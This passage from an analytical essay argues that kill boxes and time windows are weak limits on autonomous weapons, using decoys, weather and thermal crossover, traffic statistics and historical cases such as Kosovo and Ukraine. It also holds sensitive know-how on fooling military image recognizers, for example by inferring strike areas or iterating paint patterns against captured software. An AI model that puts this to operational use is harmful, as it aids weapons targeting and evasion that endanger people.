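Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 2005, could search an area by itself, but British forces in Afghanistan chose not to rely on that ability. The original version carries a small radar in its nose, and after launch it compares the echoes with stored signatures of armoured vehicles. It is meant to ignore anything that doesn't match, such as cars, buses and buildings. The crew can program it to search only within a certain area and to destroy itself if it finds no target there.

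The missile therefore already had limits on target type and area. But British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person in the loop, and a missile that picked its own target after launch could not meet that requirement. In 2008 the Ministry of Defence ordered an urgent modification of more than 300 missiles. The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, kept the radar and added a laser seeker. Someone points a laser at the chosen vehicle, and the missile homes in on the reflection, using the radar to help follow a moving target.

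The rules of engagement explain the decision, but a search area would also have been a poor substitute there. The designers had built the radar version to stop columns of tanks, while the Taliban had almost no tanks and drove the same pickups and motorcycles as everyone else. A missile that ignored ordinary vehicles would have ignored the Taliban's too, unless it accepted pickups as targets, in which case it would also have accepted a farmer's. Redrawing the box could not have fixed this, because whether a pickup was a target depended on who was in it and what they were doing.

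A person with a laser can also be wrong about that. The change gave the crew a chance to look at one vehicle, and at the people around it, before and during the attack. They could decide not to fire because children were walking past, a reason unrelated to recognizing the vehicle. A radar designed to detect armour cannot take the children into account.

The radar-only missile was still useful in some settings. In September 2011, British Tornado aircraft fired a salvo of them at a group of military vehicles in the desert near Sebha, in southern Libya. The radar had been designed for targets of that kind, and there was little else nearby for it to detect. British practice thus fits the idea that the setting matters a good deal. It also suggests that the setting has to include the vehicles the enemy uses and who lives nearby, which a list of coordinates does not show.

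### Places without civilians

These examples all come from towns or from countryside where people live. Some places are empty of civilians, and there a boundary can keep an autonomous weapon away from them. The open sea is one such place, if a radar search has found no shipping close enough to enter the area before the time limit expires. On land, the best case is perhaps a fortified line, where minefields and fences keep people out, soldiers on both sides have watched the ground for months, and civilians have no reason to drive through.

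The reply is largely right. With no civilian vehicles, F is close to zero even if the recognizer is mediocre, and with no bystanders, b is zero. An army that used autonomous weapons only in such places would avoid nearly all the harm described so far, but it would give up most of the places where it might want to use them.

Planners need evidence that these areas contain no civilians, and fortifications alone are not enough. The Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas is about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, is fenced and mined, and has been watched by armies since 1953. Yet a farming village, Daeseong-dong, stands inside its southern half, with fewer than 200 residents. Planners could easily leave the village and its fields out of a kill box because their location is well known, but someone who reasoned only from the fences would have concluded that the zone was empty.

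Fortified lines also move. Pokrovsk was well behind the front in 2022, but three years later there was fighting in streets where people still lived. The claim that no civilians are present is much stronger for a line that has stood in open fields for a year, with no inhabited house within several kilometres, than for one that reached a town last week.

Even a fortified line with no civilians contains people whom nobody may attack, such as medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. There are probably more of them there than anywhere else. A weapon that attacks only tanks poses a fairly small risk to them, but one that attacks people could still mistake them for legitimate targets.

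## Decoys and an enemy who responds

Enemy soldiers have a strong reason to find out where attacks fall and to change what is there. They can bring in decoys, drive their tanks out, or disguise them. A kill box fails the fourth test for a good proxy because drawing it can change the mix of objects inside it.

An invented case shows how large the effect can be. An army places three decoy tanks at each of ten sites where it expects air attack. One site is a weapon's kill box and also holds ten real tanks. If the weapon's recognizer reports 90% of real tanks and 80% of decoys as tanks, it reports 9 real tanks and 2.4 decoys on average, so about one report in five is false. The army then works out which box the weapons are using and moves all 30 decoys into it. The recognizer now reports 24 decoys along with the 9 real tanks, so nearly three reports in four are false, and all of them would be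 if the real tanks left.

The recognizer works as well at the end as at the start, and the ground and the boundary are the same. Testers could measure its error rate on decoys, but not how many decoys it will encounter, because the enemy decides that after the test.

### How an enemy finds the box

An enemy can estimate the boundary of a kill box without seeing the order that sets it, because each strike reveals another point inside. If strikes fall at random across a box, k of them span on average (k − 1)/(k + 1) of its width. Nine strikes span an average of 80% of the width and 80% of the height, so a rectangle drawn around them covers about 64% of the area. After 19 strikes, it covers about 81%. Real strikes cluster around targets, so they reveal less about the edges of the box but more about where in it strikes are most likely.

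If kill boxes follow a standard grid, an enemy who knows where the grid lines run can work out from a single strike which square was open, but not when it will next be open.

Decoys can also lead a commander to keep using the same box, because weapons appear to be hitting tanks there. This gives the enemy more time to fill the box with decoys. The mistake is harder to notice if the weapon sends back no video.

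### What NATO hit in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Throughout the campaign, aircraft returned to Kosovo to look for dispersed tanks and guns. Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions in an A-10 attack aircraft, describes the work in *Attacking Fielded Forces*. He stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire and saw more decoys as the war went on.

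In *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), Rebecca Grant, a consultant to the US Air Force, gives four counts of the damage and defends NATO's figures.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| US-led survey team's draft, as reported by Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |
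| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives NATO's breakdown of the 181 strikes pilots reported on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks and confirmed 67 more strikes from other evidence. They judged that 19 reports were duplicates and that nine strikes had hit decoys. They could not confirm the remaining 60.

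Known decoys therefore account for 5% of the reported tank strikes. Across all types of equipment, NATO identified 25 decoys among nearly 2,000 reported hits, a little over 1%. That is far less than the war's reputation suggests, but the true number was probably higher. According to *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, NATO counted a strike as successful if the aircraft had attacked what appeared to be a valid target and a second source supported this. The second source could be the cockpit video, and a dummy that fooled the pilot might look just as real on video. Some of the 60 unconfirmed tank strikes may also have hit decoys. If all of them did, decoys would account for 38% of the reported tank strikes.

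The larger dispute is about why the survey team found so few wrecks. Grant argues that the Yugoslav army took them away on about a hundred heavy transporters as it withdrew. *Disjointed War* says the army had few such vehicles and that the survey team saw no drag marks, but Castle reports that NATO's evidence included tracks where tanks had been dragged off. Yugoslavia later declared 1,016 tanks under an arms control agreement, only nine fewer than before the war, though the declaration may not have been honest. Against the low count, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* points out that the survey team's figures came from a working draft, which analysts later combined with other evidence.

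NATO probably destroyed far fewer tanks than it first announced, though nobody has settled how many. For a commander who wants to know what is in a kill box, the 60 unconfirmed strikes matter more than the total. They made up a third of the reported tank strikes, and NATO's review could not establish what they had hit, even with about 200 people, satellite pictures, video and access to the ground.

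### Other ways to change what is in the box

Besides setting out dummies, the Yugoslav army used civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules put off limits as targets. Haun watched soldiers take these vehicles and drive them from village to village to expel the inhabitants. A recognizer looking only for armour would have missed those soldiers, while one that also accepted cars as targets would have endangered the people they were expelling. On 8 April a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles to Haun, who went to look and found a column of refugees.

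Pilots probably also mistook some civilian vehicles for military ones. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the survey team's finding that many places where pilots had reported destroying a tank or troop carrier contained numerous wrecked military and civilian vehicles. The team thought it reasonable to assume that pilots had misidentified many of them. These errors may have outnumbered the strikes on decoys, but nobody seems to have counted them.

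The object at a location could also change between NATO's last look and the attack. In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, an unnamed Yugoslav military official said that troops fired their missiles and then replaced the batteries with mock-ups, which NATO aircraft came back to bomb. The official had an obvious reason to boast. If the story is true, NATO's photographs could have been accurate when taken.

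Avoiding detection also had drawbacks for Yugoslav forces. During the war, Kozaryn of the American Forces Press Service quoted a NATO spokesman who said that they had split into smaller units to avoid detection, which left them less mobile and more exposed to ambush by Albanian guerrillas. An attacker may be satisfied with that result even if its weapons hit very little.

### Replica launchers in Ukraine

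In the summer of 2022 Ukraine set out wooden replicas of the rocket launchers that the United States and its allies had sent. Russian drones spotted them and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the replicas had drawn at least ten of these missiles after a few weeks, and that Ukraine was making more replicas.

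The figure comes from one unnamed official on the side that built the replicas, although the newspaper also spoke to American officials and reviewed photographs. Some indirect evidence supports it. The United States had sent 16 HIMARS launchers, and the Pentagon said all 16 were accounted for, but a US diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more than 16. Russia might have been exaggerating, or it might have mistaken replicas for real launchers.

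As in Kosovo, the decoys fooled people, this time through pictures from a drone, so the case gives no error rate for software. It does show that a good replica can fool a person who studies the picture, and that a replica can stand in a field for weeks before anyone attacks it. A new kill box opened around that field for only ten minutes would still have contained the replica.

### Tyres on bombers

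Satellite pictures from 2023 showed Russian bombers at Engels air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine, with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that identify targets by matching them against stored images. It cites recent remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

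In CSIS's transcript *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore gives a "classic unclassified example" in which many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane once someone puts tyres on its wings. She does not name Russia or give figures. Her remark is good evidence that the trick can work on some software, but weaker evidence of what the Russian air force intended, though The War Zone's reading is plausible. An earlier article, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, says that nobody knew how well the tyres worked and that this would depend on the weapon.

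When tyres cause the recognizer to miss a bomber, the weapon may keep searching, which could put other objects at risk, such as a fuel lorry. If a munition would have attacked the bomber nine times in ten, and tyres cut that to three in ten, it now flies on to the next object seven times in ten instead of once. Russia also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, which could cause the opposite error of recognizing a bomber where there is none.

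The Russians did not need to work out where any boundary lay, because an air base stays in one place and its location is well known. A box drawn tightly around the runway would keep the runway surface the same, but the Russians would still control how their aircraft looked.

### Testing against something built to deceive

Ordinary clutter resembles a tank only by accident. Zhou and colleagues describe radar systems in which one processing stage separates targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter. They treat deliberate interference separately, as a question of robustness. The MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR datasets contain no decoy tanks, so a high score on either doesn't show how often a recognizer would mistake a decoy for a real tank.

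A stricter threshold helps much less against decoys than against lorries. In the earlier invented example, scores centre on 0 for lorries and 4 for tanks, and the threshold is 2.5. If a good decoy's scores centre on 3.5, with the same spread, the recognizer accepts 84% of decoys. To accept only 0.6% of decoys, the rate at which it accepts lorries, it would need a threshold of 6 and would miss about 98% of tanks.

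The original threshold would, however, reject 93% of poor decoys if their scores centred on 1. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in remarks quoted by The War Zone that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. Better recognizers force the enemy to spend more on each decoy, which may limit how many it can build.

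Engineers can also retrain the software once they have seen a new trick. Moore complained about how long this takes. If it takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something other than tyres on the wings the next day. Her command wanted users in the field to label new pictures and retrain models themselves. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics do.

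Faster retraining creates a testing problem, because showing a low error rate takes a long run of error-free trials, and those trials count only for the version tested. Engineers can quickly rerun stored images on each new version to check whether the update has damaged performance in familiar conditions. But this is a much weaker test of how the system handles the enemy's new trick, because they may have only a handful of pictures of it.

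### Chaff from a friendly ship

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a group of American and British warships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, material that reflects radar and can draw a missile away from a ship. Two or three miles away, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles, in automatic mode. The gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

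This account comes from GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of the US government's investigation of wartime exposure to depleted uranium. It attributes the burst to a malfunction but gives no cause for the malfunction. The gun may have had a fault, or it may have treated the cloud as an incoming missile because nothing in its settings ruled that out. The fix would depend on which explanation is right, but in both cases the gun fired at a false target that an ally had put there for good reason.

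According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, chaff and flares confused the missile's guidance, and it crossed close behind the battleship before HMS Gloucester shot it down. So the Missouri's decoys apparently worked against the Silkworm, but they also drew fire from the Jarrett.

A shorter window would have been little use, because ships release chaff when a missile is coming, which is also when a crew most wants an automatic gun switched on. An average over a quiet month at sea would show almost no chaff near the ship, and would badly understate how much there is in the few minutes when the gun is likely to fire. Navies can at least coordinate when and where their own ships release chaff, but they can't do this with an enemy.

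### A decoy in a field and a decoy beside a house

A strike on a decoy counts as a false engagement wherever the decoy stands, but the harm depends heavily on what is nearby. If the decoy is beside an occupied house, the strike could kill a family. If it is in an empty field, the strike wastes a munition and may even spare civilians. The analyst Rob Lee told The Washington Post that a Kalibr missile fired at a replica in a field can no longer hit a Ukrainian city.

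In the invented box with 30 decoys and ten tanks, a weapon with four munitions would fire about 2.9 of them at decoys on average. If every decoy stood in open fields, those strikes would hurt no civilians. If a quarter stood beside houses, and each strike there hurt two people, the expected number hurt would be about 1.5, even though the recognizer's false alarm rate would be the same.

A kill box can limit the harm decoys cause. If the commander excludes inhabited areas from the box, with enough margin for the blast, attacks on decoys inside it will mainly waste munitions. The enemy may respond by parking its real tanks among houses, but the weapon would not be authorized to attack them there.

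The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits camouflage and decoys as ruses of war but forbids using civilians to shield a military target. US officials accused the Yugoslav authorities of using civilians this way at Korisa, a village in Kosovo, in May 1999. According to *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields*, published by the US military's media service DVIDS, American F-16s dropped eight bombs on a site planners had identified as a police command post with artillery. Refugees were sleeping beside it, and Serbian officials said 79 of them died.

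The Pentagon's spokesman said that the authorities had apparently moved the refugees there, next to a building they must have known was a target because NATO had already hit many like it. He was speaking for the side that dropped the bombs, and his account does not prove what the authorities intended. On his account, someone who has seen which kinds of building NATO attacks can predict the next target without knowing the attack's boundaries or timetable. A better recognizer would still have identified the command post as a target.

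### Short and unannounced windows

One reply is that an enemy can't adapt to a kill box it doesn't know about. If the weapon arrives without notice, searches for an hour and does not come back, nobody has time to gather decoys from across the front. Haun's experience in Kosovo supports this. He found that the same tactics rarely worked there for more than a few days, which suggests that the Yugoslav army often needed days to adapt, much longer than an hour.

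In the invented example, if the commander can choose unpredictably among ten boxes, the enemy has to spread out its decoys, and about one report in five is false instead of nearly three in four. But even a very short window doesn't remove the three decoys already in each box. The commander also needs worthwhile targets in several boxes, because if all the tanks are in one valley, the enemy knows where the attack will come.

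The advantage shrinks when the attacker keeps returning to the same area. Grant notes that early in the Kosovo war, NATO had too few aircraft to cover the province for more than a few hours a day. These short windows recurred over the same ground for weeks, and between them Yugoslav troops had time to move equipment and set out decoys.

The enemy's time to respond also starts at the first sign of an attack, which may come well before the window opens. In the earlier example of a drone flight at noon and a search from one until three, troops who noticed the drone have three hours before the search ends. A crew that needs two hours to replace a missile battery with a mock-up will finish at two o'clock, halfway through the search. The staff could skip the drone flight to preserve surprise, but would then know less about what was in the box.

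Secrecy also puts civilians at risk. The 1977 protocol requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning that gives the place and time of an attack allows civilians to leave, but it also allows enemy troops to bring in decoys beforehand.

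## Weather, light and the length of the window

Setting the boundary of a kill box does not keep the weather or daylight inside it constant, but a commander can sometimes choose both by choosing the hours of the attack. The length of the window also affects how much else, including the traffic, can change after the last observation of the area.

### What each sensor loses

Particles in the air scatter radiation much more when they are at least as large as its wavelength. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), so fog, smoke and dust all scatter it. Many thermal cameras work at around 10 micrometres. Most smoke particles are smaller than that, so a thermal camera can often see through smoke that an ordinary camera can't. Fog droplets are about 10 micrometres across, so thick fog blocks the view of both cameras. Smoke and fog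 hardly affect a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres.

| Condition | Ordinary camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Needs lamps or an image intensifier | Works, but contrasts change as things cool | No effect |
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Little better in thick fog | Little effect |
| Dust and smoke | Loses contrast quickly | Often sees through thin smoke, less often through coarse dust | Little effect |
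| Rain | Blurs and hides distant objects | Evens out temperatures | Heavy rain weakens short wavelengths, and wet ground reflects more |
| Snow | Hides the ground and its colours | Warm engines stand out, cold vehicles may not | Wet snow absorbs the signal, dry snow mostly lets it through |

Rain can affect a radar recognizer even after the sky has cleared, because wet soil often reflects several decibels more than dry soil. In the test by Jang and colleagues, a computer-made change of 3 decibels was enough to cut accuracy sharply.

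The harm that fog does to a camera depends on distance. A standard formula gives the contrast between an object and its background as

C = C₀e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance through the fog, and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If the visibility is 1 kilometre, a lorry 50 metres ahead of a car keeps 86% of its contrast. A weapon looking at the same lorry through a kilometre of fog gets 5%. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), which tested detection from drones, found that dense fog and a high viewpoint together blur an object's features, and that software then mistakes parts of the background for targets.

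### A detector trained on clear days

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 road pictures taken in clear daylight. They then tested the detectors, with no further training, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured performance with mAP50, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Scores fell by 0–3% in fog, 16–24% in snow, 19–35% in rain and 50–63% at night.

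The clear pictures came from American roads and the others from Swiss ones, so differences in place and camera may have contributed to the falls along with weather. The change of country probably doesn't explain most of the fall at night, because the fog pictures came from the same Swiss collection and the detectors did about as well on them as on the clear American ones. The figures show how far a clear-day test result can mislead someone who relies on it at night. They don't show the limits of a camera in the dark, since a detector trained on night pictures should do better.

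The score averages over all the thresholds a detector might use, so, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, it does not directly give the misses or false reports at the threshold in use. Those errors are important for a weapon. Mahin and colleagues also published the share of trucks found and the share of truck reports that were correct. We can use those shares and their object counts to estimate roughly how many false trucks a detector reported. The table gives these estimates for YOLO11m, which scored highest in clear weather.

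| Condition | Fall in mAP50 | Trucks found | False truck reports per 100 cars and buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | – | 59% | 1.6 |
| Fog | 0% | 49% | 1.9 |
| Rain | 24% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Snow | 24% | 43% | 3.9 |
| Night | 54% | 23% | 1.7 |

The detector's usual score was by far the worst at night. But false reports were about as common at night as on a clear day, and more than twice as common in snow. Its errors at night were mostly missed trucks, while in snow it also reported many trucks that weren't there.

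I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers. The night pictures contained only 22 trucks, of which the detector found five. Some false reports may be second boxes drawn around a real truck, and the thresholds may have differed between conditions. But a staff that read only the headline score could postpone a night attack until a snowy morning and end up with more false engagements.

### Weather crosses the boundary

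A wind of 36 kilometres per hour carries a bank of cloud across a box 10 kilometres wide in about 17 minutes. The weather inside a smaller box is more uniform at any one moment, but it can change across the whole box sooner. A box 1 kilometre wide could go from clear to covered in under two minutes.

A few places have dependable weather. A desert gets little rain, and some valleys fill with fog on most autumn mornings. A commander can use these patterns to choose an area, but they are averages, and the weather on the day of an attack may differ.

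Time limits control these conditions better than kill boxes do, though how much better depends on the condition. Astronomers can predict sunset to the minute years ahead, so a window from ten in the morning until noon reliably ensures daylight, although clouds can still remove every shadow in the box. Rain is harder to predict. Forecasters can follow a band of rain on weather radar and say fairly reliably whether it will arrive within the hour, but much less reliably whether a thunderstorm will form over one valley in six hours. Dust is harder still because moving tanks and exploding weapons raise it, so the first strike may obscure the second target.

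A time window is therefore a proxy for weather only for as long as the forecast is reliable. A shorter window leaves less time for the weather to change, and it lets the staff wait until shortly beforehand to choose the hour. A window fixed three days ahead loses the second advantage, even if it lasts only ten minutes.

### When a tank is as warm as the ground

A thermal camera can distinguish a vehicle from its background only if the two give off different amounts of heat radiation. Thin steel warms in the morning sun and cools in the evening faster than soil and water do, so a parked vehicle may be warmer than the ground in the afternoon and colder before dawn. The two temperatures meet twice a day, usually some time after sunrise and again around sunset. During these periods, called thermal crossover, the vehicle may almost vanish from the image.

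The temperature difference between a target and its background is often small to begin with. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) uses a difference of 1.25 °C for a tank. Kim and An (2025) report in *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* that detectors working on low-contrast thermal images at night draw duplicate boxes, miss small objects and confuse classes.

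How long the bad period lasts depends on how fast the temperatures pass each other. If the recognizer needs a difference of at least δ degrees, and the difference is changing by g degrees per hour as it goes through zero, the bad period lasts 2δ/g hours. With invented values of δ = 0.5 °C and g = 2 °C per hour, that is half an hour. A staff could leave that half hour out of the window, with some margin on each side. Under heavy cloud, everything warms and cools slowly. If g falls to 0.25 °C per hour, the bad period lasts four hours, and on a wet winter day there may be no good period for a vehicle with a cold engine.

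Thermal crossover is among the easier conditions to plan for, because its timing follows the sun. Engineers have worked on forecasting it for decades. In *Prediction of thermal crossover based on imaging measurements over the diurnal cycle*, Retief, Willers and Wheeler (2003) predicted it from thermal images taken through the day and night. A staff with recent thermal images of the area, a weather forecast and some knowledge of the vehicles should be able to estimate when it will occur.

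The difficulty is that one box can have several crossover times. Rock and sand hold heat longer than grass, so a vehicle on a rocky slope and one in a meadow disappear at different hours. *WiSARD* (2023), a collection of aerial pictures for mountain rescue, includes a scene of people on a rocky shore whose bodies were close to the temperature of the rocks. The thermal detector missed them completely, while the one using visible light found them. (In another scene, with a person partly hidden, the results were the other way round.)

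Midday and afternoon can also be bad times for detecting people in thermal images. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) reports that the ground can be close to human body temperature at midday and for several hours afterwards. The paper draws partly on drone flights over volunteers playing poachers, but there were few flights and nobody recorded the weather, so they don't show how often this happens. Still, an order that excluded only dawn and dusk would allow the weapon to be used on a hot afternoon.

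Low contrast mainly makes a weapon miss its targets, but it can also endanger civilians by changing which objects get hit. Suppose a recognizer usually reports nine tanks and one lorry as targets in a box. At crossover, six of the parked tanks become indistinguishable from the ground, while the lorry stays bright because its engine is running. The recognizer now reports only three tanks and the lorry. A weapon with four munitions would probably have used them all on tanks before, but now it attacks all four reported objects, including the lorry.

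### How long the last look stays true

Even if the light and weather hold, the commander's knowledge of the area gets older. Suppose a drone confirms that a box contains no civilian vehicles, and that such vehicles enter at an average rate of r per hour. If they arrive independently and the rate is steady, the chance that none has entered after t hours is

P = e^(−rt)

With r = 0.5, or one vehicle every two hours on average, the chance is 78% after half an hour, 37% after two hours and 5% after six.

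t is measured from the last look, so in the earlier example, with a drone flight at noon and a search from one until three, t reaches three hours and the result is 22%. Counting only the two-hour search window would give 37%.

Solving the formula for time gives the longest a staff can wait for a chosen level of assurance, t = −ln(P)/r. To be 95% sure that nothing has entered when r = 0.5, the attack has to end within about six minutes of the last look. On the desert road with 60 vehicles an hour, it has to end within three seconds. A time limit can therefore provide this assurance on a quiet track, but no practical window is short enough on a busy road.

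The formula rests on several assumptions, and each can fail.

If the rate changes over time, rt becomes the total number of vehicles expected since the last look. A village road might carry one vehicle every two hours for most of the week and 20 an hour when the market opens. If the last look was at seven and the market traffic starts at eight, the staff should expect 20.5 vehicles by nine, and the chance that none has come is practically zero.

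Vehicles may not arrive independently. If they still average one every two hours but travel in convoys of ten, a convoy arrives only every 20 hours on average. The chance that nothing enters in two hours rises to 90%, but a convoy that does enter brings ten vehicles full of people. Families fleeing a town travel like this. They may also be fleeing the attack itself, in which case the first strike raises the arrival rate for the rest of the window and the earlier traffic count no longer predicts how many vehicles will enter.

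If a drone watches a road for two hours and sees one vehicle, the staff's natural estimate of r is 0.5 per hour, but one vehicle is very little evidence. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per hour, and over that range the chance that nobody comes in the next two hours falls from 97% to 0.4%. Watching for longer narrows the interval, provided that next week's traffic is like this week's.

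The last look may also have missed someone, which can easily happen when people are in cellars. The formula starts from what the staff knew, so it doesn't correct for such a miss. If there was a 20% chance that the drone had overlooked a vehicle, the 78% after half an hour falls to 62%.

One assumption errs in the other direction, because vehicles leave the box as well as enter it. The formula e^(−rt) gives the chance that no vehicle has entered since the last look, which is lower than the chance that the box is empty at a given moment. If each vehicle takes ten minutes to drive through, a box with r = 0.5 is empty about 92% of the time, however old the last look is. That figure applies to a weapon that looks once and strikes. For a weapon that searches the box continuously and could attack whatever passes, e^(−rt) is the better estimate because every vehicle that enters during the search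 counts.

### Four seconds or nine hours

Existing weapons that find their own targets differ widely in how long they search. BONUS, an artillery shell developed in Sweden and France, releases two submunitions above a group of armoured vehicles. Each one spins as it falls and scans the ground in a narrowing spiral. If it detects a vehicle, it fires a metal slug at it; otherwise it destroys itself. BAE Systems' *155mm BONUS* (2017) gives the search area as up to 32,000 square metres (a circle about 200 metres across) and the speed of descent as 45 metres per second. Gerhardsson's presentation *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (2002) gives the starting height of the search as about 175 metres, so the search lasts about four seconds.

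Harpy is an Israeli loitering weapon that finds enemy radars by detecting their signals. The manufacturer's brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (IAI, 2025), calls it "fully autonomous". *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists an endurance of nine hours and a range of 200 kilometres. A working paper from the Project on Ethical Autonomy at the Center for a New American Security gives a flight time of at least 2.7 hours and a range of 500 kilometres. The sources may be describing different versions or defining range differently.

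| | BONUS submunition | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent searching | About 4 seconds | Up to 9 hours |
| Area searched | 0.032 square kilometres | A designated area, with no standard size published |
| Sensor | Infrared and laser | Radio receiver |
| What the user knows beforehand | Where a particular group of vehicles is | What kind of radar to attack |

Nine hours is more than 8,000 times as long as four seconds. But a BONUS shell fired at long range also spends a minute or two in the air, so a fairer comparison counts the time from the last report before firing. If civilian vehicles enter the area at a rate of r = 0.5 per hour, the chance that none has entered is 98% after two minutes and 1% after nine hours.

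Because the search is short, the user has to know more about where the targets are before launch. The Project on Ethical Autonomy makes this argument about a similar American weapon, which can't go looking for tanks and so is useless unless someone already knows where they are. By contrast, IAI advertises that operators can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location, so it may strike a place that no one has observed beforehand.

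A small footprint can also make a mediocre recognizer tolerable. Gerhardsson reports a firing test of 25 submunitions with targets inside the search area. Nineteen detected a target, three raised false alarms and three detected nothing. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate per submunition could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 31%. The 25 submunitions together searched at most 0.8 square kilometres, so they raised at least 3.75 false alarms per square kilometre. At that rate, a weapon searching a box of 100 square kilometres would raise about 375. The rate is tolerable for BONUS because each submunition searches so little ground, and one that raises a false alarm hits something within about 100 metres of where the gunners aimed.

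Harpy's sensor avoids most of the problems with weather and light. Fog and darkness don't stop a radar from transmitting, and thermal crossover doesn't affect radio signals. The weapon's evidence about its target is also current, since the radar has to be transmitting for Harpy to find it. Everything else known at launch can go out of date. A mobile radar may have driven into a town since then, and the radio receiver can't detect whether there are flats next to it.

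Its relative Harop searches with a camera instead. IAI says Harop can spend nine hours searching a designated area for targets such as tanks and command posts. In spring or autumn, when sunrise and sunset are about 12 hours apart, a nine-hour search begun at a random time has a 75% chance of including a sunrise or sunset, compared with 17% for a two-hour search. Harop normally has an operator watching its video, who can see when it gets dark. A fully autonomous version would need tests covering day, night and the change between them.

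A range limit controls where a loitering munition can strike, but it does not limit how much the surroundings can change over the nine hours. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a suggestion by Shelby Smith that loitering munitions with set limits on their range might offer an element of control without human monitoring. Boulanin and colleagues note, however, that longer operation and greater mobility generally make a weapon less predictable, because it covers more ground and its surroundings change over time.

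A defender of long windows could point out that armies already act on old information. Some cruise missiles fly for hours, and the Project on Ethical Autonomy acknowledges that their controllers may not have a current view of the target when the missile hits. The controllers rely on the nature of the target and the likely harm at its location. The comparison is fair up to a point, because cruise missiles do kill people who enter a targeted building after launch. But staff can study one building for weeks, count who comes and goes, and pick the hour when it is emptiest. For a weapon that may strike anywhere in a large area, they would have to do this for every place where a target might turn up.

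### A recognizer that ages between attacks

A short window doesn't protect against changes that happened before it opened. If a recognizer is tested in March and used in June, the enemy may have repainted its lorries, welded cages over its tanks or brought in a new type of vehicle in between.

In 2026, for example, Russian forces painted black and white stripes on military lorries. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty) that the stripes may help hide the lorries from Ukrainian drones that use AI. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that a striped lorry no longer looks like the pictures the software was trained on, but he expected any particular pattern to work only briefly. Novak (2026) reports in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* that many people doubt the paint works, because human operators still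 take part in the key decisions. That doubt would not apply to a weapon with no operator.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the stripes reduce detection. If they do reduce it, the old test result was out of date as soon as the stripes were painted, and restricting the attack to a certain valley and hour would not have revealed that.

Other recognizers become less reliable over time in the same way. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) reports that this happens to microphone-based drone detectors because the seasons change the background noise and new drone models make new sounds. Engineers can test for seasonal changes in advance because the seasons repeat, but they can't record a drone that the enemy hasn't built yet.

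Malware detectors have faced this problem for longer. *Trident* (2026) describes how classifiers trained at one date gradually get worse as attackers change their programs. Some attackers submit early versions to public detection services and keep editing until nothing flags them. An army usually can't test its paint on the enemy's recognizer, but it may be able to if it captures a drone with readable software, like the one from Zaporizhzhia. With a working copy of the software, it could try one paint pattern after another on a lorry until the software no longer detected the lorry.

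Most of these changes make a recognizer miss targets, but changes to civilian vehicles can also cause false alarms. If volunteers driving food to a front-line town fit their vans with the same anti-drone cages that soldiers use, a recognizer that has learned to associate cages with military vehicles will start misidentifying the vans as military. Testers will not discover these errors until they add caged vans to the test.

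## Adding observable conditions to an area and a time window

If the box and time window cannot keep a condition steady, a commander can write the condition into the order. The weapon may then fire only inside the box, during the time window, and while the condition holds. Each condition needs a limit, a way to measure it, and a rule for what the weapon does when no measurement is available.

### One order, written twice

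Suppose a commander sends a weapon with four munitions to hunt tanks in a box 5 kilometres square. An order that relied on area and time could be very short:

> Attack tanks inside the box between 13:00 and 15:00. Make no more than four attacks.

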